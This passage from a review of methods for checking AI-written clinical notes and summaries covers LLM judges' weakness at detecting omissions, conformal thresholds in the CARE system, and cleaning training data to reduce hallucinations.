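Even the best model in the study had a four-level F1 below 60%. Unclear labels explain some of this. On the summaries of patients' messages, the physicians' agreement was only 0.56 (alpha), and no model's F1 exceeded 42%. But on the Spanish translations, the physicians agreed almost perfectly (alpha 0.94), and the best model still reached only 55%.

Newer models have not solved the problem. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, most of them more recent, on 388 MedVAL-Bench items. The highest accuracy was 63.1% and the highest macro-F1 was 57.5%. Both came from small models built to choose among fixed options instead of writing text. The model with the highest macro-F1 had 4 billion parameters, and a 27-billion-parameter version of it reached only 55.4%.

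Du and colleagues required an immediate answer, while the MedVAL study let models reason step by step first. Du and colleagues also left out the leading commercial models. For both reasons, current models may be able to do better than these results. Still, the results suggest that being newer doesn't by itself make a model reliable at grading risk.

F1 understates how useful the grades are for some purposes, because it treats all wrong grades alike. A high-risk draft graded as moderate lowers F1 as much as one graded as no risk, although an expert would read the first draft and perhaps not the second. On 190 radiology summaries, MedVAL-4B's grades had a correlation of 0.83 with the physicians' grades, compared with 0.26 for ROUGE-L. The training data included this task, so the correlation may be lower on other tasks. A hospital whose clinicians read every draft could still use such grades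 to decide which to read first.

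## What AI judges detect and what they miss

Most of the checkers described so far take each statement in a draft and look for support in the source. They can't detect what the draft leaves out, and the CREOLA doctors found more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A simpler check is to give an LLM judge the transcript and the note and ask whether anything is wrong or missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this check on 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a sound note and a copy with one planted error. The judges were good at spotting added or altered text, but most did little better than chance when a fact was missing.

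Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and they designed one of the methods they recommend. They have released the pairs, the prompts and the judges' answers, so other researchers can check the comparison.

### Flaws in clinicians' reference notes

To test for omissions, researchers need to know what a note should contain, so they often treat a clinician's note of the same consultation as the right answer. Fox and colleagues had a language model compare 98 such clinician notes with the consultation transcripts. PriMock, the set that CREOLA mostly used, supplied 53 of the notes, and ACI-Bench, a public set of simulated American consultations, supplied 45. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Missing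 facts were the most common discrepancy. Some notes removed the doctor's uncertainty, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

The 100% figure comes from a single model applying a strict standard, and PriMock's notes are brief by design. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *FactsR* (2025), clinicians' notes scored 0.922 for agreement with the transcript, while notes that a model wrote directly from it scored 0.971.

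Clinicians leave things out of their notes on purpose and write down things that nobody said aloud. Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, collected 45 rehabilitation sessions in which the therapist's note had about one word for every 13 spoken. A draft graded against such a note loses points for including a true detail that the therapist skipped, and for lacking something the therapist saw but never said aloud, which an AI scribe could not have captured.

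### Building an answer key from the transcript

Fox and colleagues therefore took their facts from the transcripts:

1. A language model lists the facts in a transcript without access to any note. Three further model checks test whether the transcript supports each fact, whether it matters clinically, and whether outside information has crept in.
2. A model repairs the clinician's note until it agrees with the list. This becomes the sound note.
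3. Another step finds every place where the note mentions a given fact.
4. Software or a model makes a copy with one error, by removing a fact, adding a false statement or altering a true one.
5. Models from two different families check the copy, and the researchers discard pairs that fail.

The team had written some of the consultations itself and listed the facts in each. For 27 of these, the model recovered 646 of the 650 listed facts using only the transcripts. But 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check.

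Removing a fact from a clinical note is hard because notes repeat information. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of attempts to completely remove a fact failed. Often a trace of it remained, or the edited note no longer read naturally.

The benchmark therefore includes partial removals. Suppose Mr Hale's note has "No known allergy to penicillin" in the history and "Amoxicillin is suitable, as he has no penicillin allergy" in the plan. A complete removal deletes both statements. A restatement case deletes only the one in the history. In a fragment case, only part of the fact remains, such as a remark that the doctor asked about allergies.

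The main test used 495 pairs based on 112 sound notes: 150 complete removals, 86 fragment cases, 57 restatement cases and 202 pairs with added or altered content. All 202 came from an earlier version of the benchmark, built by a somewhat different procedure. That difference doesn't seem to explain the results, because the gap between the two kinds of error widened slightly when Fox and colleagues counted only the newly built omissions.

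### Comparing two notes and judging one

A paired comparison tests whether a judge gives the flawed note a lower score than the sound one. The result is the share of pairs in which it does, plus half the share of ties, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, the best of the eight basic judges scored the note with the omission lower in 43% of pairs and scored the two notes equally in 41%, for a result of about 0.63 (0.43 + 0.41/2).

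This measures what a judge can do under ideal conditions. A hospital has only the draft, with no error-free copy to compare it against, so it needs to know how often the judge flags a flawed note and how often it wrongly flags an error-free one.

The eight judges used the same GPT model with different prompts. Some checked only faithfulness, and others also checked completeness. Each judge gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked some judges once and others eight times, combining the eight answers. The last two columns of the table show how often each judge flagged single notes.

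| Task | Answer | Times asked | Pairs: added or altered | Pairs: omissions | Flags notes with an omission | Flags sound notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
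| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

A note with a sentence missing can still be faithful, so a judge that checks only faithfulness, as in the top four rows, is right to pass it. The lower four rows test omissions fairly, and there the judges still reached only 0.54 to 0.63. On single notes, the two yes/no versions flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of the sound ones.

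The judges in the same table detected hallucinations fairly well. Even the simplest one, in the top row, flagged 84% of single notes with added or altered content, at the same 8.9% false-alarm rate.

Rewording the prompt changed little. Composo's own commercial judge was instructed not to count omissions as errors, and its paired result on omissions was 0.518. Deleting that instruction changed the result to 0.505. Telling the judge to report important omissions raised the result to 0.556 and the detection rate from 13.1% to 25.6%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%.

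### A second model and physician-labelled errors

Fox and colleagues repeated two of the eight designs with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content, but 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions, so the gap between the two is not specific to one model. Gemini did much better than the equivalent GPT judge on single notes, however. When scoring both faithfulness and completeness, Gemini flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and only 2.1% of sound notes, while the GPT judge flagged both kinds at nearly the same rate.

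Some of Gemini's advantage may come from reasoning, which can't be turned off in Gemini. The GPT judges ran without reasoning, and their answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. On a subset of 151 pairs, giving a GPT judge a large reasoning budget raised its paired result on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. Its results on added and altered content also rose, so the gap between those and omissions remained. The near-chance results in the table are therefore a poor guide to how well a current model can do when it is allowed to reason.

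Fox and colleagues also tested the eight judges on errors that the researchers had not planted, using 300 texts from MEDEC, the physician-labelled error set also used to test MedVAL. The best judge had an AUC of 0.811 and detected 51.3% of the flawed texts at a 10% false-alarm rate. MEDEC tests medical knowledge more than faithfulness, and it contains no omissions. On the omissions in the researchers' own benchmark, the same judge had an AUC of 0.575. Fox and colleagues found no comparable outside labels for omissions.

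MEDEC also shows that a stricter prompt can look better mostly because the judge flags more often. Adding completeness to the instructions raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.800 to 0.811.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a different task. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, they asked three models whether chatbots' answers to patients left out anything important. The best AUC was 0.56 against clinicians' own labels and 0.66 on a larger set that GPT-4.1 had labelled using clinicians' criteria. Adding examples to the prompts changed how many answers the models flagged but hardly improved the AUC.

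An AI judge can correctly flag an answer as incomplete but misidentify what is missing. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only about a quarter of the time. In one case, the clinician noted that the answer didn't warn about weights that could fall on a pregnant patient's abdomen, while the judge flagged missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A physician who followed up only on the judge's reason would have missed the risk from falling weights.

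### Why omissions are harder to find

An AI judge can compare a false allergy in a draft with the transcript, but a missing allergy leaves no phrase to compare. To detect the omission, the judge has to work out every fact that the draft should include.

Models also struggle to detect omissions outside medicine. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a poem and an edited copy and asked what had changed. Three models scored around 99% (F1) at finding inserted lines, but between 30% and 74% at finding missing ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism is the cause, because a gap contains no tokens to attend to. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the placeholder also shows the model where to look. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may score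 much higher.

Placeholders marking missing text don't help in checking a clinical note, because whoever inserts one must already have found the omission. Physicians may not share AI judges' difficulty with omissions. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

### Checking facts in both directions

The alternative is a completeness check, which reverses the faithfulness check by looking in the draft for each fact in the source. This replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with narrow ones, such as "Does the note mention the amoxicillin?" *MED-OMIT*, an earlier measure for medical summaries, listed the facts in a conversation and identified the ones a summary left out.

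Mr Hale's first draft needs both a faithfulness check and a completeness check. It omits that he started amoxicillin, which a completeness check would find but a faithfulness check would miss. It also contains the invented claim that he stopped smoking, which a completeness check would miss because smoking is not on the list of facts from the doctor's note.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions of the completeness check. Their pipeline uses separate steps:

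1. One model lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without access to the note.
2. Another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. The judge decides whether the note contains each fact, and a further check reviews the ones it calls absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The other version puts the procedure into a single prompt, written by an automatic prompt optimiser, that tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one. The judge did poorly at first because it had no tokens for reasoning, and so no room to make the list. With up to 12,000 reasoning tokens, it gave nearly all sound notes a perfect 10, so any lower score could count as a flag.

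| Method | Detects notes with an omission | Detects critical omissions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% | – | 6.5% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 39.7% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt, majority of three runs | 36.9% | 58.9% | 6.2% |

If 200 of 1,000 notes had an omission like those in the benchmark, the pipeline would flag 49 of them and 22 sound notes, so about 69% of its flags would be correct. The single prompt would flag 74 of them and 50 sound notes, so 60% of its flags would be correct. Both would miss well over half of the omissions.

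The pipeline's flags are more useful to a clinician because each one names the missing fact. The single prompt gives only a score, so someone has to reread the note to find the problem. The single prompt is much cheaper, at 4.6 cents a note against 45 cents for the pipeline, but the lower figure appears to cover one run, and reaching the published detection rate takes three.

How the pipeline uses its answers matters as much as the list. The list has about 38 facts, so one missing fact lowers the share present by only 2.6 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between notes. On the subset of 151 pairs, flagging a low share detected 7.6% of omissions. Flagging any missing critical fact detected 20.6%, using the same answers and with the same 2.1% false-alarm rate.

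The pipeline therefore depends on deciding which facts are critical. When the pipeline also flagged notes for missing supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but false alarms rose to 35.7% because good notes often leave such details out. The grading is also debatable. One of the authors, a physician, reviewed ten of the facts that had triggered flags and at first agreed that only one was critical. After seeing the model's reasoning, the physician accepted six as critical and considered all ten important enough to belong in the note.

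The pipeline also has an advantage on this benchmark because it resembles the way Fox and colleagues built the test. Both start by using the same model to list facts from the transcript. The shared model doesn't fully explain the pipeline's results, because a cruder method with different prompts, in which the judge model listed the facts, separated the pairs about as well. But that method flagged 98.7% of the sound notes, because it looked for about 62 facts per consultation, including many that no clinician would write down.

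The evidence that listing facts helps is weaker for the single prompt. An ordinary prompt with the same reasoning budget separated the pairs just as well as the fact-listing prompt (0.670 against 0.669). The fact-listing prompt was usable on single notes because it gave sound notes a perfect score, but Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the ordinary prompt would do the same. The pipeline's separate answers seem to help more than reasoning alone. The pipeline's simpler version, which doesn't grade the facts, reached 0.786 on the same pairs, while a single-score judge with both a reasoning budget and a ready-made list of facts reached 0.699.

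### When the fact survives elsewhere in the note

Neither method works when the main statement of a fact is missing but a restatement remains. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 restatement cases. The single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate.

Whether a checker should flag these notes is debatable, since the information is still there. Fox and colleagues argue that it is often in the wrong place. In 55 of the 61 restatement cases they built, the surviving statement was under a different heading, so a reader who consulted only one section would miss it. A colleague who looked for Mr Hale's allergies in the history, for example, would find nothing, even though the plan mentions them. But in 37 of the 61 cases the surviving statement was in the assessment or plan, where a careful reader would probably see it. Restatement cases matter less than complete removals,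 and most are better described as misplaced information.

A checker could look for each fact in the section where it belongs. Fox and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it.

### Thresholds on real notes

Each flawed note in the benchmark has one planted error and is paired with an unusually complete note. To test the methods on ordinary drafts, Fox and colleagues ran three of them on 261 notes by commercial AI scribes from their companion audit, *One note in three* (2026). The audit had confirmed an omission in 87 of the notes and found no errors in the other 174.

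| Method | Detection on the benchmark → real notes | False alarms on the benchmark → real notes |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 8.3% → 29.9% | 6.5% → 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% → 51.7% | 2.7% → 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% → 85.1% | 6.2% → 44.2% |

Real notes leave out more, so every method flagged more of them. The pipeline found an average of 2.0 missing facts per real note, compared with 1.1 per benchmark note. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real omissions that the audit missed.

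Lowering the single prompt's threshold from 10 to 8 cut the false-alarm rate to 5.2%, with a detection rate of 32.2%. Fox and colleagues chose this threshold using the same notes, so it may perform slightly worse on new ones. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a hospital would need to set the threshold using checked notes from the product it uses.

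The pipeline's flags were still informative. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of these it appeared to identify the same missing fact as the audit.

### What deleting doubtful text does to a note

A system that deletes doubtful statements can raise a draft's faithfulness score while making it less complete. Suppose a strict checker accepts only the fever and cough, one of the four claims in Mr Hale's first draft, and deletes the rest. The share of supported claims rises from 25% to 100%. But the checker has also deleted the pneumonia, which was a reasonable inference, and a colleague reading the remaining sentence would not learn what is wrong with Mr Hale or how his doctor is treating it.

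When hallucinations are rare, deleting every flagged sentence can remove many correct ones. At CREOLA's error rate, if a checker catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences, this would delete about four correct sentences for each hallucination. Some of the deleted facts would still appear elsewhere in the note, but many would not, and a second judge would probably not notice they were missing.

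*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect outside medicine. When models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, they caught planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions. A review that can only remove items can correct the extras but not the omissions, so omissions make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

An evaluation of a filter should therefore report how many of the source's important facts remain after filtering, as well as how many of the remaining statements are supported. A system can also restore missing facts. Hossain and colleagues list the medical concepts in a transcript, find those absent from the draft, and give the model up to two supporting passages for each one, with instructions to add it. In every test, this increased the share of the clinician's documented content that appeared in the draft,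 by up to 7.1 percentage points. But the model has to add every listed concept that its passages support, and no step first removes the unimportant ones, so the revised note could fill up with details that a clinician would have left out on purpose.

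## Setting a limit on missed errors: CARE

Changing a judge's threshold trades false alarms against missed errors, as Fox and colleagues found on real notes. The scores alone don't determine which threshold is better. A hospital has to decide how many sentences its clinicians can review and how many missed errors it will accept.

With CARE (Conformal Assessment for Risk Evaluation), a system from a team mostly at Stanford University, the hospital chooses the rate of missed errors it will accept, and the system calculates the threshold from labelled examples. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *CARE* that average error stayed below a 15% target on five kinds of summary. On long hospital records, though, clinicians would have had to reread about two-thirds of the source.

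### From a target to a threshold

CARE uses conformal risk control, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). The hospital first needs a calibration set of summaries in which every hallucinated sentence is labelled. The checker gives each sentence a support score from 0 to 1 and flags sentences that score at or below a threshold λ. Each summary then gets a loss, which measures how badly the flagging failed. For hallucinations, the loss is 1 if any hallucinated sentence is unflagged and 0 otherwise.

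Suppose a judge gives the claims in Mr Hale's first draft these scores: fever and cough 1.0, pneumonia 0.5, penicillin allergy 0.4, smoking 0.1. If pneumonia is labelled a fair inference, the allergy and the smoking are the two hallucinations.

| Threshold | Flagged | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Smoking | 1 |
| 0.4 | Smoking, allergy | 0 |
| 0.5 | Smoking, allergy, pneumonia | 0 |
| 1.0 | Everything | 0 |

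The best threshold for this draft is 0.4, but nobody could know that before checking it. The method instead picks one threshold that works well enough across the calibration set:

$$\hat{\lambda} = \min\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}$$

Here *n* is the number of calibration summaries, *R̂*(λ) is their average loss at threshold λ, *B* is the largest possible loss, and α is the target. The chosen threshold is the lowest one that passes, which produces the fewest flags.

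With 199 calibration summaries, losses between 0 and 1 and a target of 10%, the condition is

$$\frac{199}{200}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{200} \le 0.10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{R} \le 0.0955$$

The observed average loss must therefore be at most about 9.5%. Each loss is 0 or 1, so at most 19 of the 199 summaries may contain a missed hallucination.

The small adjustment accounts for the next summary, whose loss is still unknown. If that summary comes from the same population as the other 199, any of the 200 was equally likely to be the new one, so its expected loss is the average over all 200. The formula uses the worst case and counts the new summary as a twentieth failure, which makes the failure rate 20 in 200, or exactly 10%.

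The argument works only if raising the threshold can never increase the loss. Missed hallucinations meet this condition, because extra flags can't make a checker miss more. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that this is why the search can start at the least cautious setting and stop at the first one that passes. A loss that also counted false alarms could rise with the threshold, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can then miss its target by almost any amount.

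### One threshold for hallucinations, two for omissions

In the main experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries. GPT-5 labelled the errors for calibration and testing, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini acted as the judge that would run in daily use. The judge rates each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0), and the average of the five ratings is the support score.

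Omissions need a separate check that starts from the source. The judge scores each source sentence on its importance and on how likely the summary is to have left it out. CARE shows the sentence to the clinician only if both scores reach their thresholds. In Mr Hale's case, the fever is important but already in the draft, so CARE would not show it, but it should show the amoxicillin.

The loss for omissions is the share of a document's important missing sentences that CARE fails to show. If it shows 19 of 20, the loss is 0.05. A document without omissions has a loss of 0.

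A hospital has to choose the two thresholds together. Suppose it sets the importance threshold so that it misses 10% of omissions, then adds a coverage threshold to shorten the list. The second threshold can remove omissions that passed the first. When Bedi and colleagues tried this, the average share of missed omissions reached 49.8% on one dataset, against a target of 15%.

CARE avoids the problem with a procedure from *Learn then Test* (2021). It goes through 441 pairs of thresholds in an order fixed beforehand, starting with the pair that shows the whole source and moving towards stricter ones. For each pair, a statistical test checks whether the calibration data are strong enough to rule out a true average loss above 15%. The procedure stops at the first pair that fails. CARE then uses the passing pair that shows the fewest sentences.

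Running hundreds of tests would normally let some unsafe pairs pass by luck. Here, an unsafe pair can pass only if the first unsafe pair in the sequence does, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The procedure needs at least 19 calibration documents because, with only 18, an unsafe pair could get a perfect result by luck more than 5% of the time.

### Missed errors and review work

Four of the five datasets are clinical, and the fifth consists of biomedical research articles. Bedi and colleagues set both targets at 15% and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the documents into calibration and test sets. Most datasets had 350 documents for calibration and 150 for testing, but the consultations had only 37 for testing.

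| Source → summary | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Summary sentences flagged | Average share of omissions missed | Source sentences to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation → visit note | 12.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 29.3% |
| Hospital notes → brief hospital course | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 62.0% |
| X-ray findings → conclusion | 5.7% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 26.4% |
| All notes from a stay → discharge summary | 12.8% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 65.7% |
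| Research article → abstract | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

CARE looks practical for detecting hallucinations. It raised an average of 3.7 flags per visit note, and these covered 87.5% of the hallucinated sentences. Judging from the published rates, about a fifth to a half of the flags were correct, depending on the dataset.

On X-ray reports, the error was much lower than the target allowed, probably because the scores are coarse. Five answers, each with three possible values, can only average to a multiple of 0.1, so gradually lowering the threshold may have no effect at first and then remove many flags at once.

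The omission results are much less practical. A discharge summary's source averaged 359 sentences, and a clinician would have to review 236 of them. That number is high largely because of how GPT-5 labeled the data. It marked 61% of the source sentences, or about 219, as important and missing from a summary of about 36 sentences. No summary of that length could include them all, even allowing for the fifth of the source that repeats earlier text. Many of the sentences marked as omissions are details that a good summary would leave out.

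Other ways of choosing the thresholds show how much review it takes to catch more errors. These figures are for the brief hospital courses, whose sources averaged 115 sentences.

| How the thresholds were chosen | Sentences to review | Average share of omissions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 on the calibration set | 30 | 40.3% |
| Both fixed at 0.5 | 59 | 18.6% |
| CARE | 71 | 10.4% |
| Importance and coverage calibrated separately, each with half the error allowance | 78 | 6.8% |
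| Importance only | 88 | 10.0% |

The rule with the highest F1 requires the least reading but misses four times as many omissions as CARE does. Using importance alone wastes the clinician's effort on important sentences that the summary already covers.

CARE required the least reading on three of the five datasets among methods with the same statistical guarantee. On those three, its advantage was only 2% to 6% over a simpler rule that multiplies the two scores and sets one threshold on the result. On the other two, the X-ray reports and the research articles, the simpler rule required less reading than CARE. The benefit therefore seems to come more from using and calibrating both scores than from CARE's particular search.

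### A poor scorer means more flags

Conformal methods can meet a target whatever the quality of the underlying model, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. A poor scorer just has to flag more. On visit notes, with the same 15% target, the share of sentences flagged for hallucination was:

| Scorer | Sentences flagged |
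|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.4% |
| Entailment classifier | 48.3% |
| AlignScore, a trained consistency scorer | 66.3% |
| Similarity of meaning | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model | 100% |

Qwen missed no errors because it flagged every sentence, which does not help a clinician. GPT-5-mini's lead may be partly artificial because it belongs to the same family as GPT-5, which supplied the labels. The two models' outputs may match for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

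Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, reached a different conclusion about scorers. On biographies checked against Wikipedia, a small entailment model matched or beat the language models they tried as scorers, and in one comparison it used less than a hundredth of the computation. But their scorers were open models, some of them very small, and clinical text may be harder for a general entailment model, so a hospital would need to compare scorers on its own documents.

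The share of sentences CARE has to flag also depends on which model writes the summaries. To meet the same target, it had to flag 62.0% of sentences when GPT-5 wrote the visit notes instead of Llama, and 37.8% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Bedi and colleagues suggest that the judge rated more of these models' sentences as only partly supported. A hospital that upgrades its summariser could therefore have several times as much to review.

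### What the guarantee covers

CARE guarantees that a new summary has at most a 15% chance of containing an unflagged hallucination, on average over summaries like those in the calibration set. Summaries without hallucinations count as successes, so CARE can meet this target while catching fewer than 85% of hallucinations. If only 14% of summaries contained a hallucination, a checker that flagged nothing would meet it. On the X-ray reports, three of the weaker scorers left an unflagged hallucination in 15% of summaries or just under, but detected only 53% to 60% of hallucinated sentences.

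The omission guarantee also allows CARE to miss omissions in many documents. On average, CARE missed 9.1% of the omissions in a discharge summary, but it missed at least one in 93.6% of the summaries.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the expected loss averages over both the calibration data and the new case. A hospital, however, calibrates once and then uses the resulting threshold. In the example with 199 summaries and a 10% target, if the scores were finely graded, nearly half of all possible calibration sets would give a threshold with a true error rate above 10%, and about two-thirds would give a rate between 8% and 12%. CARE's omission guarantee is stronger because at least 95% of calibration sets must give a true average loss within the target. This stricter requirement helps explain why the omission errors in the results are so far below 15%.

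A limit on the average also does not protect each patient. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* warns that errors can concentrate among the patients a model selects for action, even when average accuracy is high. CARE's errors could concentrate in long records, for example, because these offer more chances for a mistake. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated on short discharge records and tested on long ones, 17.5% of summaries had an unflagged hallucination.

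That test also broke the method's main assumption, that new documents resemble the calibration set. A new hospital or summariser can break it too. When omission thresholds were moved between the five datasets, 19 of 20 transfers stayed within 15%, but mostly because CARE had been so far below the target to begin with. Chen and colleagues found less margin when they calibrated on GPT-4's claims and tested on another model's. Accuracy could fall below the promised level, especially on mathematics problems. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also pushed accuracy below the target. In either case, the hospital would have no warning unless it kept labelling new documents.

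The guarantee also depends on what is labelled an error. In one published example, a visit note includes an instruction for a man with heart failure to schedule a follow-up appointment, which the doctor doesn't seem to have mentioned in the consultation. The judge scored the sentence 0, but GPT-5 had labelled it supported, so CARE's flag counts as a false alarm even though it looks correct. If the judge had passed the sentence, it would not have counted toward the published error rate.

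Two clinicians labelled 46 documents as a check, and CARE flagged 88% of the hallucinated sentences they identified. For omissions, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians slightly less than they agreed with each other, with an F1 of 0.66 against 0.72 on visit notes. A hospital could calibrate on its own clinicians' labels instead. It could also give dangerous errors more weight, which CARE doesn't yet do.

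### Withholding, deleting or flagging

Earlier conformal methods often withhold the whole text when the model seems unsure. Bedi and colleagues tested a version that rejects a summary if any sentence scores at or below a threshold. To meet the 15% target, it rejected 83.6% of visit notes and 81.2% of discharge summaries. A rule based on the average score rejected 59.3% of visit notes. Many of the rejected summaries contained no hallucination.

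CARE flags 13.7% of the sentences in visit notes, but this can't be compared directly with the lowest-score rule's percentage, which counts whole summaries. At the same threshold, CARE would flag at least one sentence in every summary that the lowest-score rule rejects. CARE's threshold can't be lower than that rule's, because releasing a summary with one error flagged and another missed counts as a failure only for CARE. CARE must therefore flag at least one sentence in at least 83.6% of visit notes. Clinicians would still have to open most drafts, but they would keep the text and know which sentences to check.

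Other methods delete doubtful claims and release the rest. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often left an empty or uninformative answer, which standard scoring counts as factual because it contains no false claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) also criticises filtering for leaving answers incomplete and proposes calibrating how the model generates text instead. CARE leaves the draft unchanged, so a false alarm adds reading time but doesn't remove a true fact.

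CARE only helps if clinicians act on its flags. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the CARE paper, reviewed 75 summaries, about half of them with flags from an earlier version of the system. They highlighted 50.4% of omissions without flags and 60.3% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The share found with flags rises to 79.0% if it also includes omissions that CARE showed but the clinician ignored. Flags did not increase review time.

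The edited summaries showed no clear benefit from CARE. By GPT-5's labels, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of hallucinated sentences with CARE and 47% without it, but the flags don't seem to explain the difference, because clinicians edited flagged and unflagged sentences at similar rates (51% and 58%). One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch, which may have hidden some of the flags' effect.

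## Removing hallucinations: cleaner training data, revision and quotation

CARE flags sentences but leaves clinicians to correct them. Other methods try to remove hallucinations before a clinician sees the draft, or to stop the model from writing them.

Two things can make results for such methods look better than they are. If the detector that guided a repair also scores the repaired text, the errors it misses aren't counted. A summary can also become more faithful just by containing less, since it then has fewer statements that could be wrong.

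### Hallucinations in doctors' own summaries

Some hallucinations come from the texts that models learn from, as Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*. They studied discharge instructions, the plain-language summaries that patients take home, in a public set of records from a Boston hospital. Two sixth-year medical students compared 100 of these doctor-written summaries with their source, the brief hospital course in the same discharge note, and found 286 hallucinations.

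Most of these were probably not mistakes. Only 15 contradicted the hospital course, and the rest added something it didn't contain. The doctors, like the writers of the human summaries in VeriFact's test, knew things that weren't in the source. The hospital course averages 552 words, about a quarter of the full note's text before the instructions.

During training, a model is given only the hospital course and a summary containing details that are not in it. The model can learn to include details that are missing from its input, and for a new patient it has to make them up.

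### Cleaning 100 examples

The students marked the shortest run of words that had to change to make a statement correct. If a summary gave a pacemaker rate of 50 but the hospital course gave 40, they marked only the "50". Each marked span got one of eleven labels: nine for kinds of unsupported detail, such as a condition or a time, one for contradictions and one for medical errors. Two invented drugs in one sentence counted as two hallucinations. General advice such as "Please take your medications as prescribed" did not count.

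Marking spans lets an editor clean a sentence without deleting all of it. If a summary told Mr Hale to take amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day for a week, an annotator would mark only "for a week", and the rest could stay. Hegselmann and colleagues made a cleaned copy of the 100 summaries by replacing hallucinations with useful facts from the hospital course, or deleting them where no fact fitted.

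Each student spent 36 hours on the 100 summaries, including time to settle disagreements. Only 54% of the hallucinations in the final set were ones that both had marked independently.

The researchers then trained Llama 2 70B on either the original or the cleaned summaries. They also tested GPT-4 with five examples of either kind in its prompt, and with no examples. Each version summarised the same 20 new hospital courses, and the students labelled the summaries without knowing which model had written them.

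| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, none | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

With the original examples, Llama hallucinated nearly as often as the doctors had. Cleaning the examples cut its rate by 40%. The summaries stayed about as long and kept as many key facts, so the improvement doesn't come from saying less. But the number of hallucinations varied widely between summaries, and with only 20 summaries per version, chance could still explain the difference.

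The evidence that cleaning helps GPT-4 is weaker. Its total fell from 14 hallucinations to 8 with cleaned examples, but leaving the examples out worked about as well, with a total of 9.

### The metformin dose

Hegselmann and colleagues illustrate the effect with an invented patient who has heart failure, pneumonia and diabetes and takes metformin, a diabetes drug. The hospital course mentions a suggestion to increase her metformin after discharge but gives no dose. After training on the original summaries, Llama generated the instruction "increase your Metformin to 1000mg twice a day". After training on the cleaned summaries, it generated instructions to continue her medications as before and to see her primary care doctor about adjusting her diabetes drugs.

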